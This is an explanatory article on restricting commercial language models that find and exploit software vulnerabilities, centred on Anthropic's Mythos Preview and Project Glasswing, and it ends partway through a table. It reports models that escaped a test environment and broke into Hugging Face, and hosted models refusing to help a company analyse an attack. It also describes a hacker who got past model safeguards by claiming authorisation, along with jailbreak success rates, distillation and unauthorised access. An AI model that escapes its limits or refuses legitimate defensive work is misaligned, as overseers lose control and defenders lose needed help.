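# Can commercial language models that find security bugs be restricted, or access to them withdrawn?

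## What can be restricted, and the argument that it is too late

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its owner did not allow. Finding serious vulnerabilities used to require specialists, but large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can now do much of that work. They are as useful to attackers as to people who repair software.

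In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In June a US government order led the company to switch off two later models for all customers. Meanwhile, Chinese developers kept publishing strong models that anyone could download. Critics of restriction argue that the capability has already spread too far to contain. Supporters answer that even a few months' delay gives software makers time to fix the flaws the models find.

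### How a language model finds a flaw

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic use the model to find vulnerabilities. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and tell the model to look for a vulnerability. The model reads the code, picks out places where something might go wrong, runs the program to test each suspicion, and adds debugging code where it needs more information. It then reports a bug or says that it found none. To cover a large project, the researchers run many copies at once, each on a different file, starting with the files most likely to hold a serious flaw. Code that takes in raw data from the internet ranks well above a list of constants. A final copy of the model reviews the reports and filters out the trivial ones.

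The harness is the software that gives the model files and tools and checks its results. Many serious flaws are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the space reserved for it. An existing tool called AddressSanitizer detects these reliably, so the harness can quickly check the model's guesses. Fuzzing, an older automatic method, runs a program on millions of random inputs to find ones that make it crash. It rarely finds flaws such as a login page that lets in the wrong person, because nothing crashes. Mythos Preview could compare what such code does with what a login function is meant to do, though Carlini and colleagues concede that they have no check for this type of bug as reliable as AddressSanitizer is for memory errors.

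Anthropic did not train the model specifically for this. Its researchers attribute the skill to general improvements in "code, reasoning, and autonomy". This is a developer's explanation of its own product, and no experiment isolates the cause, but it is consistent with how the work is done, since a programmer repairing a bug also reads unfamiliar code, guesses how it fails and runs it to check. Coding skill does not reliably bring security skill, though. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), an assessment of a coding model from Meta, also starts from the expectation that models good at coding may be able to automate security work, yet the model it covers did no better on the security tests than other open models. Still, a developer who makes a model better at repairing software should expect it to become better at attacking software too.

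Finding a flaw is only part of an attack. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, distinguishes finding vulnerabilities from developing exploits. A vulnerability is a flaw such as a place where a program accepts more data than it has room for. An exploit is a working attack that uses the flaw, for instance data arranged so that the overflow runs the attacker's code. A model can be good at one and poor at the other. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, found flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts.

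Besides having an exploit, an attacker has to choose a target, get in, stay in and avoid detection. Evaluators therefore test the stages separately. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports separate results for self-contained hacking challenges and simulated attacks of many steps. A restriction may hinder an attacker at one stage but not at another.

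### Four things one might take back

A hosted model runs only on computers that its developer controls or licenses, so the developer can cut off one customer or all of them, and a government can order it to do so. The June order, an export-control directive, suspended access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone in order to comply (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*). Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict the availability in the EU of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Withdrawing access stops further use of the model, but users keep the bug reports and exploits they have already saved, and other companies' models are unaffected.

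An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behaviour. The developer can delete the download page, but nobody can withdraw the copies already downloaded. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) lists the controls that stop working once the weights have been downloaded, including usage limits, access controls, watermarks and the monitoring of what users do. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that users can get round the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples they choose.

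Once a model's weights are published, the remaining obstacle to using it is the cost of the hardware. The Chinese company Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 specialised chips for its Kimi K3, whose weights it published in July 2026. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that, for anyone without such machines, being able to download a model is very different from being able to use it. A well-funded attacker can buy or rent the machines.

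Thousands of engineers know how to train such a model, and a large published literature describes the methods. A company can keep its latest methods secret and a government can limit the sale of advanced chips, which slows rivals down, but neither can take back what people already know. Rivals can also learn from a finished model by distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. In September, the US signals intelligence agency, the NSA, warned together with the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA that companies based in China were doing this to American models on an industrial scale (NSA, 2026). If Anthropic is right about where the skill comes from, the method for training a model to find bugs is also the same as the method for training a good general-purpose coding model, so it can't be restricted separately.

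Someone who finds a bug can keep quiet about it but cannot stop someone else from finding it. Software makers and researchers manage this with an embargo, an agreed period of secrecy, commonly 90 days, while the maker prepares a fix. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, name three conditions for an embargo to work. Attackers must not already know the flaw, the maker must fix it before anyone else finds it, and attackers must need longer to work backwards from the published fix than users need to install it. Models that find bugs cheaply make all three conditions harder to meet, and the fix points to the flaw, since anyone can compare the new version with the old. Defenders do have a remedy here that they lack against a copied model, because knowledge of the bug becomes worthless once users have installed the fix.

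### The means of restriction

Companies and governments have six main measures at hand, and each rests on conditions that whoever applies it only partly controls.

| Measure | What it does | What it depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Withholding a model | The developer keeps it in-house or shares it with a few chosen users | No rival releases an equal; nobody steals the weights; the chosen users fix what they find |
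| Verified access | Users who prove who they are and what work they do get fewer safeguards | Identity checks that hold up; room for small and foreign defenders as well as large firms |
| Refusals and safety classifiers | The model declines a request, or a smaller AI system that watches the traffic blocks it | Telling attack from defence by the text alone; resistance to jailbreaks, ways of asking that get past safeguards |
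| Switching a model off | The developer ends access, by choice or under orders | The weights have stayed private; users have no equal to turn to |
| Export controls | A government bars foreigners from a model, or foreign buyers from chips | Legal reach over the supplier; a way to tell who is foreign; no foreign supplier |
| Not publishing weights | The developer offers the model only as a hosted service | Other capable developers do the same; protection against theft and distillation |

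Refusals and classifiers have the longest public record. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report*, a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that safeguards had improved during the year, but that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still got past them about half the time. Better classifiers would not solve the problem raised in a Just Security article, that safeguards work as a strategy only if every model with the dangerous capability has them, including Chinese open models.

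Most of the table depends on whether the user can get a substitute. Commey defines a substitute narrowly, as a model adequate for the particular task. A free model may be adequate for finding bugs in source code but useless for running an intrusion from start to finish. The claim that comparable models are already available can therefore be true for some tasks and not others.

### The argument from irreversibility

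Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, put the case against restriction most bluntly in August 2026. Schneier, in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, was responding to an incident in July, when models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tom Uren, who writes a newsletter on security policy, had reached a similar position in June: Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". Neither sets out formal premises, but their reasoning comes to roughly this:

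1. Skill at attacking software comes with skill at writing and defending it, so whoever builds a strong coding model also builds a tool for attackers.
2. Developers in several countries build such models, and some publish the weights within months of the best hosted models reaching the same level.
3. Nobody can recall published weights or keep safeguards on them.
4. Controls on a hosted model bind only the people who use that model, and most government controls stop at the border.
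5. Safeguards cannot reliably tell attackers from defenders, because the two make the same requests.
6. So attackers will soon have a comparable model, whatever one company or one government does.
7. In the meantime, restriction keeps the best models from many defenders.
8. So restriction is futile, and may even favour the attackers.

The argument's weak conclusion is that restriction only causes delay (line 6). Schneier explicitly draws the strong one (line 8). The measures he calls "all futile" are limiting models to selected users, export controls on models and chips, blocking certain queries, compulsory kill switches and a pause in AI research. He wants the US government to promise not to ban models with advanced security skills, so that defenders can have the best ones. Uren wants governments to spend less effort on guardrails and export bans and more on securing their own and private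 systems, to prepare for a world where everyone has a model as capable as Mythos on their desk.

The claim about published weights is the strongest of these. An open model can ship with guardrails, but a skilled user can remove them, so Schneier overstates the claim when he writes that an open model cannot have guardrails at all. Commey also assumes that skilled users can remove them, but still gives the default safeguards some value against casual misuse.

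The second premise can be tested by measurement. Estimates from 2026 put the lag of open-weight models at four to eight months, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls, calls the gap on security tasks "real but narrowing". Uren's own evidence supports a weaker claim than his headline. In an independent evaluation he cites, Kimi 2.5, an open model from January 2026, was competitive with the leading hosted models on structured security tasks but weaker at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the skill that Anthropic was withholding. He also grants that attackers cannot simply tell an open model to run a whole campaign, and widespread access to Mythos-level models is still a forecast.

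Schneier's answer is that a smaller open model in a better harness can equal a leading one. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) partly supports him. In that study, the better harness helped weaker models most, raising the results of the small open model Gemma by 86 per cent, those of the Chinese model GLM by 36 per cent, and those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 2 per cent, which is within the noise. But these gains are relative to each model's own starting point, so the weaker models may still have scored below GPT-5.5.

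Uren supports the fifth premise with the case of a single hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies, telling the models that his work was authorised. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Uren concludes that only the user's intent, which a model cannot detect, separates this from legitimate security testing. This is a strong argument against relying on refusals as a barrier, but a much weaker one against verified access, which is meant to supply the missing context about who is asking.

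Schneier's example of harm to defenders comes from the same July incident. The hosted models that Hugging Face tried refused to help analyse the attack, so the company turned to a Chinese open-weight model instead. The complaint is serious, but a restriction that gave defenders more access would also address it.

On 22 June the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, issued a call to action, the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). The six officials who signed it expect AI to transform both attack and defence within months rather than years. They urge organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet, patch faster, replace unsupported software, tighten control over who can log in to what, rehearse for breaches and use AI in their own defence. Uren opens his essay,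 published the same week, with the statement, and takes it to mean that the agencies believe it is no longer possible to keep AI's offensive capabilities in benign hands. The statement does not make that claim, and it does not mention withholding models, publishing weights or controlling exports.

The call to action is good evidence that the agencies expect capable attackers soon, but not that they think restriction is pointless. Their advice is equally consistent with Uren's view and the opposite one, since an official who thought restriction would gain six months would also tell everyone to hurry. Two of the signatories lead American agencies, and their own government's order against Anthropic's models was still in force on the day they signed.

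### Delay as the purpose

Many supporters of restriction accept the weak conclusion and say that delay was their aim. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, starts from the same facts as Schneier. The cost of building the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any fixed level of skill falls fast. Skill that first required a world-class computing cluster often needs only a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years. Toner rejects permanent control because it would have to become ever more intrusive while working less and less well. She favours limited measures to lengthen what she calls the "adaptation buffer", the period before a capability spreads when society knows what is coming and can prepare.

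Anthropic justified Project Glasswing on the same grounds, as a way for defenders to start securing the most important systems before similar models became widely available. According to War on the Rocks, the company expected others to match Mythos within six to 18 months. Because the policy assumed that others would catch up, evidence that they have does not refute it. A critic would have to show that the time was too short to use, or that nobody used it.

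Defenders need the time because their job has more steps. An attacker finds a flaw, builds an exploit and uses it. A defender finds the flaw, writes a fix, checks that it breaks nothing else, ships it, and then waits for users to install it. Landolt and colleagues model this race as a game in which the AI developer moves first by choosing who gets the new model and when. If both sides get it on the same day, both speed up, but the attacker still has fewer steps. If neither side gets it, the defender doesn't gain on the attacker. The defender does best with a period of exclusive access. This result depends on estimates of how much AI speeds up each step, which the researchers took from a panel of language models, so the game helps clarify the reasoning but is not empirical evidence.

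Commey states the condition for a useful head start exactly. Selected defenders must have their protection in place before attackers obtain a substitute and before the general release. Suppose defenders finish at an average rate of μ per year, attackers obtain a substitute at a rate of λ per year, each independently and with a constant chance at every moment, and the general release comes after τ years. The probability that the defenders finish first is then

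P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

If the window is six months and attackers need about a year on average to find a substitute (λ = 0.95, one of Commey's illustrative values), defenders who need three months on average have about a 74 per cent chance of finishing in time. Defenders who need a year on average have a 32 per cent chance. If attackers need only four months, the chance for the three-month defenders falls to 55 per cent. In these examples the defenders' speed matters at least as much as the attackers', and restricting the model does not make defenders faster.

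In the same model, restriction delays only people who have no other route to the capability, so it may be futile against some attackers and effective against others. A state agency may steal weights, distil a hosted model or buy access through intermediaries. A casual criminal may have no such option, and is then denied the full capability for as long as the restriction lasts. Many defenders are in the same position as the criminal. If sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders do, restriction gives those attackers an advantage in access, which is Schneier's complaint in mathematical form. Commey adds that this alone does not make release the better policy, since release also gives casual criminals the capability and nobody can undo it.

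Delay has other drawbacks. Ee and Kraprayoon support managed access in *Beyond Glasswing* (2026), but they concede that it holds back useful products, makes developers' claims hard to check and divides organisations into those with access and those without. They compare it to a pandemic lockdown, which helps only if someone produces and distributes a vaccine in the meantime, and they doubt that hospitals, water utilities and ports will get help without a large public programme. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that the effort to control models may draw money and attention away from repairing weak systems and concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies.

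The disagreement is therefore about quantities that are hard to observe. Commey, who covers evidence up to the end of September 2026, lists several that remain unmeasured: how long capable attackers and ordinary defenders each need to get an adequate substitute by any route, how much time passes between access to a model and a working fix on users' machines, and how much harm comes from people who would have the means only if a model were released publicly.

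## Claude Mythos Preview, a model withheld from the public

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Only members of Project Glasswing could use it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners besides Anthropic: three cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, for a total of roughly 50.

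Partners could use the model on their own products and on open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits. Once those ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output. The company also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised a public report within 90 days.

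Anthropic said it withheld the model to give defenders a head start. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives a narrower motive. These Anthropic researchers worried most that the model could turn vulnerabilities into the building blocks of an exploit and then assemble them into a complete attack. Public models could already find many bugs, so the restriction mainly withheld the ability to attack with them.

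On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, which first had to meet its security requirements. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) lists power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware among the industries that the first group of partners had covered poorly. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It now expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months. In October it moved the partners into one of three tiers of its Cyber Verification Program, a verified-access scheme that security professionals can apply to join.

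### What the model could do

Anthropic's own tests showed the largest gain in exploits. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits for a set of Firefox flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 had exploited twice. The target was a stand-in for one part of the browser, without the sandbox that normally confines an attacker who breaks in. Mozilla had also already fixed the flaws, so these exploits would not have taken over the computer of anyone with an up-to-date browser.

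Another test ran the models against about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst failure they could cause, from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (full control over what the program does next). Opus 4.6's highest grade was 3, which it reached once. Mythos Preview reached grade 5 on ten fully patched targets.

The model's best-known find was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine remotely. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and turned up several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a heavily tested video library, though the researchers doubt that anyone could easily exploit it. It found another flaw in a program that keeps the virtual machines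 on a shared server apart, but failed to produce a working exploit.

The UK AI Security Institute tested the model independently. On its expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time. It was also the first model to finish a simulated attack on a corporate network, a chain of 32 steps that the institute thinks would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it a way in, and would not say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

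In this first round the model did not finish the institute's other simulation, which involves industrial control systems. According to Epoch AI, the version that Glasswing partners received completed it later, in three of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had two versions, an early checkpoint and the stronger one released in April, which explains much of the argument over whether Anthropic had exaggerated. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well and that its launch had caused no catastrophe. Some of those comparisons used the early checkpoint, and others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

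Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, into one index. On that index, the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The UK institute, AISI, saw the same acceleration in the length of the security tasks that models can complete. In February it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then rose well above that trend. So the jump was real, but Anthropic was only months ahead of its nearest competitor.

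Mythos Preview's gain in finding flaws is harder to establish. Epoch AI counted 142 per cent more high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities across 21 notable organisations in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262 per cent more in May. But spending on the search had also risen sharply, through Anthropic's credits and a similar OpenAI programme. Older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget, a possibility later tested by attempts to repeat the finds with public models. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool that several AI scanners had already checked, got only one low-severity vulnerability from Mythos Preview. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws lay mostly in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

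### The case for releasing in stages

Anthropic's researchers expect language models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, and they base this on the history of fuzzing. When large-scale fuzzers first appeared, people feared that attackers would use them to find flaws faster. Attackers did, but fuzzers have since become a standard part of how open-source projects protect themselves. They expect the same of language models once developers routinely check new code before shipping it.

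Programs in use today contain flaws that have built up over decades, and nobody has yet searched for them with a tool as good as Claude Mythos Preview. Whoever searches first will have the most to choose from. Releasing the model to everyone on the same day would favour attackers, who have fewer steps to complete than defenders. Defenders may benefit more in the long run, but a badly handled release could do great damage in the meantime.

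Defenders should therefore search first, starting with the organisations whose code is most widely used. When the maintainers of a popular library fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update is protected, including people who have never heard of the model. Supporters can use this argument to defend giving access to 50 or 200 organisations when millions are at risk. Meanwhile, organisations outside the programme can use public models to find and fix easier flaws. *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update that Anthropic published under the same title on 22 May, reports that customers had used its public model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

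Next, developers have to release the fixes and users have to install them. Wider access comes last, once safeguards can block the most dangerous uses. Anthropic admitted in May that no company, including itself, had strong enough safeguards. It planned to try new ones first on a less capable Opus model, where a failure would do less harm, and to let security professionals apply for exemptions. Without restricting access first, the company would have had to choose between releasing the model with safeguards it did not trust and leaving the flaws for customers of a less careful rival to find.

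Simon Willison, an independent software developer, accepted this reasoning on the day of the launch in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). He called extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off", but noted that describing a model as "too dangerous to release" is also a great way to create buzz.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* reports that others were reminded of GPT-2. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of that text generator for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions step by step and the full model in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two computer science graduates had published a replica. The episode, which sceptics remember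 as a false alarm, is a weak precedent for Mythos Preview. In 2019 OpenAI was forecasting how people would behave, and there was no list of defects that anyone could repair during the delay. In 2026 there was such a list, so one can ask how many of the defects the defenders repaired.

### Ten thousand flaws and 217 fixes

Anthropic reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities by 22 May. In November, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the project's public ledger showed only 217 vulnerabilities fixed. The two figures come from separate searches of different software, so they do not show that defenders had fixed only about 2 per cent of what they found.

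| | Partners' searches | Anthropic's open-source scan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who searches | About 50 Glasswing partners | Anthropic, with Mythos Preview and other Claude models |
| Software covered | Chiefly the partners' own | Open-source projects |
| Severity counted | High and critical | All levels |
| Period | Up to 22 May 2026 | November 2025 to 2 November 2026 |
| Found | More than 10,000 | 37,966 candidates, most of them unreviewed |
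| Reported to maintainers | No public total | 5,087, in 680 projects |
| Fixed | No public total | 629 patched, of which the ledger marks 217 "fixed" |

*Glasswing* (2026), from the German technology site KIberblick, points out that the ledger does not record flaws that companies such as Microsoft or Cisco find in their own products and quietly repair. Mozilla says it found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than the ledger's 217. One release from Palo Alto Networks carried more than five times the usual number of patches. The rise that Epoch AI counted across 21 organisations is further, indirect evidence of repairs, since software makers usually publish a vulnerability record together with the fix. These figures do not give a total number of repairs. Nobody outside the partner companies knows how many of the 10,000 flaws remain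 open, and Anthropic's update does not explain how the partners rated severity.

The figure of 37,966 also needs care because it is a count of candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as every distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis that Claude produced, before anyone checked it. According to the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026), last updated on 2 November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009 as real, which gives the company's 94.2 per cent "true positive" rate. That rate is based on about a sixth of the candidates, and it includes flaws that someone had already reported or that the maintainer sees no reason to fix. Maintainers had received 5,087 findings, 3,225 of them directly, without this independent check.

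The figure of 217 comes from Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts the ledger's 7,349 entries by status: 217 fixed, 4,866 reported but not marked fixed, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn. The 4,866 are 92 per cent of the 5,276 entries left after duplicates and withdrawals, and almost 13 per cent of all 37,966 candidates. Poireault mistakenly gives the 13 per cent as a share of the 5,276. Anthropic's dashboard lists more flaws as patched, 629, because it counts every reported flaw for which a fix has since appeared, whether or not the maintainer replied. Anthropic's glossary does not define the ledger's "fixed" status, so the reason for the gap of 412 is unclear.

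Repair was slow between September and November, but it had not stalled. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recorded 421 patched flaws on the dashboard in September, and by November there were 629, a gain of 208. Garrity's most damaging claim is that the ledger gained only 15 fixes over about the same two months, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings. The trend therefore depends a good deal on whether fixes are counted from the dashboard or the ledger.

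Garrity also reads the surge in duplicates as a sign that other people found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic delayed reporting them. Anthropic's glossary defines a ledger duplicate as a finding that describes the same bug as another of the company's own findings. The 1,654 duplicates therefore show poor bookkeeping and are not evidence that anyone else found the flaws. Garrity's September analysis has better evidence for that concern in the 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

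Even on the more favorable figures, the patch rate for open-source software is low. When the dashboard opened in May, it listed 1,596 reported vulnerabilities and 97 patches (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most reports were still within the usual 90-day period, some maintainers patch without announcing it, and the security community was already overloaded. By November, the 90 days had passed for all the vulnerabilities listed in May. Even if all 629 patches were for that first batch, they would cover only about two-fifths of it. Some of the remainder were duplicates or mistakes that Anthropic later stopped counting, and it may have missed some unannounced fixes, but the overload must account for much of the rest.

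The model has found serious flaws faster than people have checked, reported and patched them. By May it had rated 6,202 of its findings in open-source code as high or critical. People had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 at that level. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, including some that nobody had checked independently, and maintainers had patched 75. The company had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them. Maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious bug, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

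Anthropic responded by changing who does the checking. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announced a free scanner in October for projects that ask for it. By then the company had found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and reviewed about 6,000. Poireault reports that it had also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk. The maintainers of curl went through part of a batch of 45 such reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones. Curl is an unusually well-checked project, so other maintainers may get a smaller share of false reports, but they will still have to spend time checking each one.

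The model also seems to overrate the severity of the bugs it finds. In April, contractors who reviewed 198 reports agreed exactly with its severity rating 89 per cent of the time. A month later, reviewers gave a high or critical rating to only 62 per cent of the findings that the model had rated that way. According to Garrity, among the findings published by September that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. The samples differ, and the later ones include bugs found by other Claude models. Still, this weakens Epoch AI's suggestion that judging severity was one of the model's strengths, and means that maintainers with little time cannot rely on the ratings to decide what to fix first.

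VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, and Garrity asks whether the flaws were much use to attackers in the first place. The count is not enough to tell, since a flaw may go unexploited because it is harmless or because defenders fixed a dangerous one before attackers learned of it.

The public record shows that Mythos Preview let people find flaws much faster than volunteers could repair them. Companies that own their code and pay people to maintain it did better, and the 2,100 patches made with Opus 4.7 suggest that their advantage did not depend on access to the withheld model. A head start does little for open-source software unless someone also pays for the repairs. Donations came to only $4 million, compared with $100 million in credits for running the model.

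### Objections to a private gatekeeper

One objection is that a private company decided who would be protected. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from IAPS, a policy institute that regards the model as a national security risk, describes the programme as limited to "a few major technology companies". That description fits the launch partners better than the later members. Three launch partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also offer the model to other participants through their cloud services, so they have a commercial as well as a defensive interest in it.

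Anthropic replies that its selection rule favours code whose failure would harm the most people, and that fixes to such code also benefit outsiders. This argument holds for a widely used library, but not for a hospital whose weakness lies in its own old and badly configured systems, because no partner is going to search those. In June, when about 200 organisations were in the programme or about to join it, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It had suggested in April that an independent body, with members from business and government, might eventually take over the work. That would answer the complaint about who chooses, but the company gave no date or design for it.

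Others objected that they could not check the claims. At launch, more than 99 per cent of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched, so Anthropic could not describe them without helping attackers. Instead, it published cryptographic hashes of its reports on them. A hash is a short string computed from a document, and it is practically impossible to recover the document from the string or to find another document that produces the same string. Once a report is released, anyone can therefore check that Anthropic already had it when it published the hash. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that a hash does not prove that the report describes a real flaw.

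There were some outside checks. Willison looked up the OpenBSD fix and confirmed that the surrounding code was 27 years old, and the UK institute ran its own tests. The ledger has since given critics data to examine, and Garrity's case against the programme rests largely on numbers that Anthropic published. The partners' count of 10,000 has had no comparable scrutiny. It is also unclear whose findings the count includes, since the May update attributes it in one place to Anthropic and its partners together and in another to the partners alone.

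Anthropic may also have restricted the model because it was expensive to run. InfoQ quotes an online commenter who suspected this, and who thought the model was perhaps not good enough at other things. A company short of computing power would have good reason to limit a costly model to a few large customers and present the limit as caution. Outsiders can't rule this out, because Anthropic has not published the model's running costs or how much computing capacity the company had. Cheng and colleagues call the danger from exploits "one of our primary motivations", which implies there may have been others. But independent tests show that the stated danger was real, and a company that only wanted to ration a costly model could have raised the price. A mixed motive would be a reason to distrust the next such announcement, but the delay gave defenders the same amount of time either way.

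### The outsiders who got in

At least one group outside the programme gained access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day it was announced. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed source and documents, backed by screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems and had no sign that the activity had spread further. One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group still had access when Fortune (2026) covered the story on 23 April.

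Bloomberg's source said the group had not used the model for cyberattacks, and no one has reported an attack that contradicts this. The episode is still a problem for the case for staged release, which assumes that the developer controls who is in the first stage. Here a group of hobbyists got in through a supplier on the first day. Every partner and contractor added to the programme is another possible way in, so expanding it to answer the complaint about fairness also makes the restriction harder to enforce. Anthropic could shut the intruders out once it found them because they had reached a hosted model, but it could not have done so if they had copied the weights.

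## Repeating Mythos's finds with models anyone can use

Anthropic's reason for withholding Claude Mythos Preview would be much weaker if people could already find the same flaws with public models. Within two days of the April announcement, the security company AISLE published a test that seemed to show they could, and others soon ran their own. Most of these tests reused the few flaws that Anthropic had described in detail, especially two. One is a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, where the file-sharing code copies data from the network into a space that may be too small for it. The other, the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, is harder to see because it depends on how the code compares numbers so large that they wrap round to the start of their range.

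AISLE, Semgrep and Vidoc Security ran their tests in-house, and all three sell AI tools that look for flaws in customers' code, in competition with Mythos Preview. They gain if customers believe that the tool around a model matters more than the model. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a penetration tester (someone whom companies hire to attack their systems), says that Bruce Schneier appears to be an official adviser to AISLE, whose research he cited when he called Mythos marketing hype. Anthropic also had a product to promote, so the design of each test matters more than its headline claim.

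### Recognising a flaw and finding one

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, describes giving eight small or cheap models only the function that contains each flaw. All eight recognised the FreeBSD flaw, including a model that costs 11 cents per million tokens. Only one, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120b, explained the OpenBSD flaw in full, and the prompt given to the models included a hint to think about wraparound. Fort concedes that the results are an upper limit on what the models would manage in an unaided search.

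Giving a model the function that contains the bug removes most of the work of finding it. The FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, has roughly 35,000 files, and someone searching it doesn't know where to look or what kind of mistake to expect.

Other testers gave the models fewer hints. For Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026), researchers showed five models the whole file and then only the function, with eight runs each time. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* covers five of the published cases, with three runs for each of two models. For *Will It Mythos?* (2026), on the blog *I've done some things*, a programmer paid personally to test models on nine bugs that Mythos Preview had found, giving each model one attempt at each bug.

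| Test | Flaws | What the model was told | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fort | 2 | The function, with a hint for OpenBSD | FreeBSD: 8 of 8 models. OpenBSD: 1 of 8 in full |
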